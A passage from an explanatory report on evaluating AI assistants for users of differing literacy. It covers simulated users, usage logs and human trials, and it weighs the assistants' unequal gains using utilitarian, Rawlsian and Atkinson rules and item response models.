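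Almost any other search would look good on turns chosen because real users did badly on them. But a small model that the researchers trained on real users' messages showed no detectable bias on the same turns. It overestimated results by 0.014 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.136 for the model that had only instructions. A simulator can therefore rank systems correctly on average and still hide the failures of the users who most need help.

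Simulators trained on real messages may also help developers train assistants that people like better. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), people preferred an assistant trained with such a simulator to one trained with a role-playing model in 57.3 per cent of comparisons.

### Simulating people who struggle

Simulated users would be most valuable for groups that are hard to recruit, such as people with low literacy. *DischargeBench* (2026), which tests assistants that explain hospital discharge instructions, describes its low-literacy patient as someone who misinterprets dosing intervals and nods to hide confusion. In *Speaking at the Right Level*, Song, Anik and colleagues (2025) used simulated readers with low, medium and high health literacy to train a model that answers health misinformation. They simulated readers because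 no suitable data existed and human annotators are expensive.

Their simulated readers gave almost the same average scores at all three levels, for example 0.74, 0.73 and 0.75 with one of the trained models. Each reader rated answers written for its own level, so the similar scores could mean that every answer suited its reader, or that the simulated readers hardly differed. Showing the same difficult answer to readers at all three levels would help distinguish these explanations.

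A fluent model simulating a weak reader already understands the text, so it has to guess which mistakes that reader would make. *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation* (2026) argues that such a model may get the direction of a literacy difference right but is unlikely to get its size right, because it imitates the signs of difficulty without reproducing their cause.

In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) compared simulated pupils with real ones, using reading tests taken by 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11. The pupils in the comparison group answered 68.7 per cent of questions correctly. Six models told to answer as a typical fifth-grader, who "may not always answer correctly", scored between 95.6 and 98.5 per cent. Asking for a below-average pupil did not reliably help, since one model largely ignored the request.

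Limiting what the model could remember worked better. The researchers had it note at most four facts from the text, removed the text and then asked the questions. With Llama 3.3, this cut the gap between the simulated and real pupils' average scores from 28 percentage points to 4. But the simulated pupils often failed on different questions from the real ones. The difficulty of each question for simulated pupils had a correlation of only 0.30 with its difficulty for real pupils, compared with 0.90 between two separate halves of the real pupils. A developer who used simulated pupils to find confusing sentences in an appeal guide would often rewrite the wrong ones.

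Simulated users can also match one group better than another. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people use a GPT-4o customer-service agent on 18 tasks, such as returning an order, chosen so that simulated users succeeded half of the time on average. White American speakers of standard English succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time, and Black American speakers of African American Vernacular English 39.4 per cent. The simulated average was therefore close to the first group's but about 11 points above the second's.

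The match for the first group was partly luck, because errors on easier and harder tasks cancelled out. Results also depend on the choice of simulator. On a larger set of tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0 per cent of the time with one model as the user and 75.9 per cent with another. Researchers should therefore run several simulators and report the range.

### What usage logs can show

Logs come from real users with real goals, and once a company has them, analysing another million conversations costs little. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) used conversations with Anthropic's Claude models from one week in February 2026 to compare people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. Claude classified the conversations and judged whether each had succeeded.

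| Comparison | Higher success rate among longer-standing users |
|---|---|
| All conversations | about 5 percentage points |
| Within the same narrow task | about 3 points |
| Also adjusting for model, type of use and country | about 4 points |

Longer-standing users bring different tasks to Claude, which explains some of the raw difference between them and newer users. The rest could be because people get better at using an assistant with practice, but Anthropic acknowledges other explanations. Early users may have been more technical, and the longer-standing group excludes people who gave up.

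A gap of this size could appear simply because less successful users leave. Suppose half of new users succeed in 80 per cent of their conversations and the other half in 50 per cent, and nobody improves. New users then average 65 per cent. If half of the less successful users leave within six months and everyone else stays, the more successful users make up two thirds of those remaining, and the average rises to 70 per cent. To rule this out, researchers would have to follow the same people from the day they sign up and count those who stop.

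When Claude judges whether a conversation succeeded, it can tell whether an appeal letter looks finished, but not whether the driver posted it or won. It may also miss its own errors, or mistake a confidently written request for a successful exchange. If practised users write more confidently, the second mistake would inflate their lead over new users. A company could check Claude's verdicts by asking a random sample of users for permission to record what happened afterwards, then comparing the verdicts with those outcomes separately for new and practised users.

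Even if every conversation were judged correctly, logs of ordinary use would not measure benefit, because they include no one working without the assistant. They also rarely record a user's literacy or disability. They are better suited to finding where conversations fail, for instance where many users repeat a question.

### Checking a substitute against people

A developer can find out what a substitute is good for with a small human trial:

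1. Decide what the substitute is for, such as ranking assistants or estimating differences between groups.
2. Recruit people from each group that matters and randomly assign them to several assistants or to their usual sources.
3. Run the substitute on the same tasks, and fix its predictions before looking at the human results.
4. Compare the ranking of assistants within each group, the size of the differences between groups, and how much individuals vary.
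5. Split the human data into random halves and compare them in the same way. A substitute can't be expected to agree with people much better than they agree with each other.

Here are invented results for three assistants, as the percentage of drivers who win their appeals.

| | Fluent drivers, real | Fluent drivers, simulated | Limited English, real | Limited English, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
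| Assistant A | 70 | 78 | 35 | 72 |
| Assistant B | 64 | 73 | 45 | 66 |
| Assistant C | 55 | 66 | 38 | 60 |

Seshadri and colleagues summarise such errors by averaging the absolute differences between real and simulated success rates. Here the average error is 9 points for fluent drivers and 27 for drivers with limited English. The simulation ranks the assistants correctly for fluent drivers, but it ranks the worst assistant first for drivers with limited English. It also shows a gap of 6 or 7 points between the groups, but the real gap is between 17 and 35.

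The human trial has to be precise enough to judge the substitutes against. With 100 drivers in each cell, B's 10-point lead over A among drivers with limited English has a margin of error of about 14 points. Three assistants are also too few to test a ranking, because a random order would match the real one 1 time in 6, compared with 1 in 120 for five assistants.

| What has agreed with people | What a developer may use the substitute for |
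|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Finding possible faults, such as an assistant that never mentions the deadline, for a person to confirm |
| The ranking of assistants in each group | Choosing which versions to test with people |
| The ranking and the differences between groups | Tracking small updates on similar tasks between human trials |

These results would not show that an assistant benefits anyone, because a simulated driver without an assistant is still a language model that may know the appeals procedure. Comparing two assistants avoids this problem, because the outcome without help is the same for both and cancels out. The developer should repeat the check after changing the simulator, the tasks or the groups, and after any large change to the assistant, since people may respond differently to the new version.

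## Comparing assistants when users gain unequally

A trial may show that one assistant mostly helps strong readers while another helps everyone about equally. A council that can pay for only one has to decide how much each group's gains should count. More data would give more precise estimates of the gains but would not show how to weigh them.

Suppose three equally large groups take a test of dealing with official letters, scored out of 100.

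| | Without an assistant | With A | With B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak readers | 30 | 31 (+1) | 35 (+5) |
| Average readers | 50 | 56 (+6) | 56 (+6) |
| Strong readers | 70 | 84 (+14) | 77 (+7) |
| Mean | 50 | 57 | 56 |
| Lowest group | 30 | 31 | 35 |
| Geometric mean | 47.2 | 52.6 | 53.2 |

Assistant A has a higher mean score than B, but B has a higher minimum score and a higher geometric mean (the cube root of the product of the three scores).

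### Three rules for combining the scores

Let y be a group's score with the assistant and p its share of users. The simplest rule is

mean = p₁y₁ + p₂y₂ + p₃y₃.

Under this rule, a point is worth the same to everybody, so the 7 extra points that strong readers get from A outweigh the 4 extra points that weak readers would get from B. The rule comes from utilitarianism, the view that actions should be judged by the total welfare they produce. In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi defended averaging by arguing that someone with an equal chance of being anyone in a society would choose the society with the highest average welfare. Test scores are not the same as welfare, though, so a utilitarian could prefer B if an extra point improves life more for someone who scores 30 than for someone who scores 70.

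The worst-group rule uses only the lowest score:

worst-group score = min(y₁, y₂, y₃).

Rawls used a similar thought experiment in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in which people choose principles for a society without knowing their own place in it. He concluded that they would allow inequalities only if these made the worst-off as well off as possible. Rawls meant this rule for a society's basic institutions, and it is extreme for choosing a product. It would favour B even if A raised strong readers to 100 and weak readers scored only a tenth of a point lower with A than with B.

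The worst-group rule also penalises developers for testing more groups. If ten groups all have a true score of 50 and each estimate has a standard error of 2, the lowest estimate will be about 47 on average by chance. The rule should apply to scores, not gains. An assistant that added 12, 6 and 1 points would raise the lowest score to 42, but its smallest gain would be no larger than A's.

Prioritarianism is a position between these two. The philosopher Derek Parfit set it out in a 1991 lecture as the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who gets it. A formula that the economist Anthony Atkinson published in 1970, for measuring income inequality, can express this:

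Atkinson average = (p₁y₁^(1−ε) + p₂y₂^(1−ε) + p₃y₃^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε)).

The result is the score that, if every user had it, would be as good overall as the users' actual scores. ε sets how much priority worse-off users get, since a small gain at a score of 30 counts (70/30)^ε times as much as the same gain at 70. The formula is undefined at ε = 1, but the result approaches the geometric mean as ε approaches 1.

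| ε | Value of a point at 30, relative to a point at 70 | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the mean) | 1 | 57.0 | 56.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 54.8 | 54.6 |
| 1 (the geometric mean) | 2.3 | 52.6 | 53.2 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 48.4 | 50.5 |
| Approaching infinity (the worst group) | No limit | 31.0 | 35.0 |

The ranking changes at an ε of about 0.63, where a point at 30 counts about 1.7 times as much as a point at 70. Council members who can't agree on an exact ε may still agree on whether it should be above or below 0.63. The United Nations uses ε = 1 to adjust its Human Development Index for inequality. This is a precedent, but it doesn't show that 1 is right for an assistant.

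The Atkinson average also depends on where the scale starts. If the same test were scored from 40 to 140, everyone's score would rise by 40 and A would have the higher geometric mean, even though nobody performed differently. The council should therefore fix the outcome scale before it sees the results.

### When the groups differ in size

Suppose 10 per cent of users are in fact weak readers, 30 per cent average and 60 per cent strong. A's average gain is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.6 × 14 = 10.3 points, against 6.5 for B. A now has the higher geometric mean too, 67.3 against 64.7. B has the higher Atkinson average only if ε is above about 2.6. At that value, a point gained at a score of 30 counts about nine times as much as a point gained at 70. B still ranks higher under the worst-group rule, because that rule ignores group size.

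Giving these groups equal weight would count each weak reader six times as much as each strong reader. A council might have good reasons to do that, but it should state the weighting, because it can be hard to see in a table of group averages.

The council would not have to rank the assistants if it could offer both. With B for weak readers and A for strong ones, the scores would be 35, 56 and 84, so every group would do at least as well as with either assistant alone. People would still need a way to find the assistant that suits them, and their own ratings might not reliably identify it.

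### Separating the assistant from its users

One assistant can also look better because it was tested on stronger users. Suppose A's developer tests it on the mix of users above, while B's developer tests B on 60 per cent weak, 30 per cent average and 10 per cent strong readers. A's users average 70.3 points and B's 45.5. With the same mix as A's, B's users would have averaged 66.5, so about 21 points of the 25-point gap come from the difference in users.

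Reweighting both results to the same mix is enough if the groups explain the differences between users and everyone answers the same questions. When the questions differ as well, researchers can use item response theory, which estimates people's ability and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. *AUDITA* (2026) uses the standard version to compare people and AI models on questions about audio. In that version,

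log-odds of a correct answer = a × (θ − b).

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak answerers. A person whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly.

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, extended this approach by giving each person two abilities, one for working alone (θ) and one for working with AI (κ). A simplified model in the same spirit has two equations:

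log-odds alone = θ − b

log-odds with the assistant = κ + m − b.

If κ and θ have the same average across people, m is the assistant's average contribution. Researchers can tell from the answers people give alone whether one assistant's users were already stronger. But for someone who has used only one assistant, they can learn only the sum κ + m. To separate κ from m, they have to assign assistants at random, so that each assistant's users have the same κ on average, or have the same people use both assistants.

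Riedl and Weidmann applied their model to data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without AI. They estimate that GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, by 23. Both models date from 2024. People with high ability had the best results with AI, but people with lower ability gained the most.

Part of that pattern could come from the choice of scale. If an assistant adds 1 to everyone's log-odds of success, people who would succeed 30 per cent of the time without it gain 24 percentage points, while those who would succeed 70 per cent of the time gain 16.

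*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) gives further results from a later version of the study. A model with two separate abilities predicted answers better than one with a single ability, by about five standard errors. People's theory of mind, their ability to work out what others know and think, predicted how well they performed with AI but not how well they performed alone. This suggests that a group could gain less because its members are less practised at working out what an assistant needs to be told. The study measured theory of mind without trying to change it, so the results can't show that training would help.

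The data don't rule out a substantial benefit from AI for people with a theory-of-mind score of zero, though Riedl and Rosas also report that it gave them none. The estimated effect was −0.07 in log-odds, with an interval from −0.84 to 0.70. An effect at the top of that interval would raise someone's accuracy from 50 to 67 per cent.

A single m for each assistant could hide the inequality that the council cares about. If the test scores in the example are percentages of correct answers, assistant A adds 0.05, 0.24 and 0.81 to the three groups' log-odds, and B adds 0.23, 0.24 and 0.36. Ranking the assistants by their averages, 0.37 for A and 0.28 for B, would put A first without showing that it does almost nothing for weak readers. Researchers should let m vary with θ or estimate it separately for each group.

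The estimates also depend on the model being roughly right. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that ability in these models is defined by the model's assumptions and is not the same as observed accuracy. Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, examine how a small or unusually distributed set of AI systems can distort conclusions about those systems. A comparison of two assistants should therefore report the raw success rates next to the modelled ones.

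Usage logs are harder to analyse because people rarely do the same task. *Principal Trait Analysis* (2026) predicts success in programming sessions from traits of the user's behaviour minus traits of the task, and tests the predictions on users left out of the fitting. This can adjust for differences in task difficulty, but if an assistant changes how people behave, adjusting for their behaviour could remove part of the assistant's effect.

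### Objections to weighting

An assistant can narrow a gap by making strong users worse off. If it lowered strong readers' scores by 20 points and left the others unchanged, the gap between strong and weak readers would fall from 40 points to 20, though nobody would gain. Parfit called this the levelling down objection to valuing equality for its own sake. The three rules avoid this objection because they use scores instead of gaps. The mean would fall from 50 to 43.3 and the geometric mean from 47.2 to 42.2, while the lowest score would stay at 30. Gaps can also mislead in the other direction, since B helps every group but widens the gap to 42 points.

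A prioritarian rule can still accept a loss for strong users if weak users gain enough. For example, an assistant that raised scores by 8 points for weak readers and 6 for average readers but lowered them by 2 for strong readers would raise the geometric mean to 52.5. A council that finds this unacceptable could require that no group do worse than it would without the assistant. It could also let strong readers keep using their usual sources.

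Weighting can also be paternalistic. Researchers who give weak readers extra weight have decided that these people are badly off and that their test scores are what matters. Some weak readers may have a relative who deals with their letters, so they would rather have an assistant that is good company. Equal weights don't avoid this problem, because they also depend on a judgement about whose gains count. The council can ask people in each group which outcomes they want, and publish the ranking for several values of ε so that others can choose their own value.

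Group weights also treat everyone in a group alike. In a group that averages 30, half the people might score 10 and the other half 50. Researchers can account for these differences by applying the Atkinson formula to individual scores within each arm of a randomised trial. The formula uses only people's outcomes with the assistant they were assigned, so researchers don't need to know how much any one person benefited, which nobody can observe. The test has to be long enough that differences due to luck aren't mistaken for inequality between people. A single score of zero would also make the geometric mean zero.

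Developers might reply that they aren't responsible for everything that stops people from benefiting. If a council rejects appeals that aren't in formal English, weak readers may lose their appeals no matter what the assistant does. This is a good argument against blaming a developer for a low worst-group score, but a council choosing between two assistants still needs to know which works better under its rules, which apply to the users of both. The rule on formal English can affect that comparison, because an assistant that drafts the formal letter may overcome it. The council is responsible for the rule, and changing it may help weak readers more than buying a different assistant would.

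The hardest objection to answer is that a single score hides the reason for a difference. B might help weak readers because they understand its explanations or because they copy its answers, and an average can't show which. Riedl and Rosas describe a way to separate these possibilities. They divide the information about whether an answer will be right into what only the person supplies, what only the AI supplies, what both supply, and what appears only when the two work together, which they call synergy. On questions that the AI couldn't solve alone, people did better with it than without it by 0.80 on the model's scale (interval 0.59 to 1.01), a gain that copying correct answers can't easily explain.

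However, their definition of synergy is broad enough to include knowledge that a person already had but used only after talking to the AI. A user who just needed a second look at the question could therefore count as an example of synergy, so a developer would want to know whether a simple reminder to reread it would have worked as well.

Users can also mistake an assistant's answer for new evidence when it only repeats what they already know. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) describes an MIT model of human-AI teams that concerns this kind of mistake. Suppose two explanations start out equally likely, and a doctor reads a test result that makes one of them 80 per cent likely. The assistant reads the same result and also reports 80 per cent. If the doctor counts this as independent evidence, the odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent. Telling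 the doctor which evidence the assistant used might remove this error, but a better AI model would not. The council therefore needs the step-by-step results and the conversation logs as well as a ranking.

### A reporting table

Suppose the council runs a trial with 2,700 people. In each reading group, it randomly assigns 300 people to A, 300 to B and 300 to their usual sources. The people using their usual sources provide the scores without an assistant in the first table. Scores have a standard deviation of 20 within every cell. The figures in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

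| | Assistant A | Assistant B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to weak readers | +1 (−2.2 to 4.2) | +5 (1.8 to 8.2) | −4 (−7.2 to −0.8) |
| Benefit to average readers | +6 (2.8 to 9.2) | +6 (2.8 to 9.2) | 0 (−3.2 to 3.2) |
| Benefit to strong readers | +14 (10.8 to 17.2) | +7 (3.8 to 10.2) | +7 (3.8 to 10.2) |
| Average benefit, equal groups | +7 (5.2 to 8.8) | +6 (4.2 to 7.8) | +1 (−0.8 to 2.8) |
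| Average benefit, actual shares of 10, 30 and 60% | +10.3 (8.1 to 12.5) | +6.5 (4.3 to 8.7) | +3.8 (1.6 to 6.0) |
| Geometric mean of scores, equal groups | 52.6 | 53.2 | −0.6 (−2.7 to 1.5) |
| AI-alone score | 93 | 90 | +3 |
| Not tested | Screen reader users, people who know no English, use beyond one session | The same | |

With equal groups, it is unclear which assistant has the higher mean or the higher geometric mean, because both intervals include zero. The trial does show that weak readers do better with B and strong readers with A, and that A clearly leads at the actual shares. A council that published only the equal-group averages would report its least certain results.

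The AI-alone scores help show how much benefit is lost between the model and its users. Weak readers score 31 with an assistant that scores 93 alone, so a slightly more accurate model would probably do little for them. But these scores are a poor basis for ranking the assistants. In *ChatBench*, Chang and colleagues (2025) compared models alone with people using them on 396 questions, drawing on 7,336 conversations. The AI-alone scores did not predict how accurate people were with the models' help.

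The table should state that each person had only one session, because the results could change as people learn when to rely on an assistant. Berger and colleagues argue that most research underestimates what people and AI can achieve together because participants get little chance to learn this.

Leaving out a group can greatly affect the comparison under one rule and barely affect it under another. Suppose screen reader users make up 5 per cent of all users, and the table's shares describe the other 95 per cent. A would lose its lead on the mean only if screen reader users scored about 72 points lower with A than with B. Under the worst-group rule, B would lose its lead if they scored below 31 with B and higher with A.
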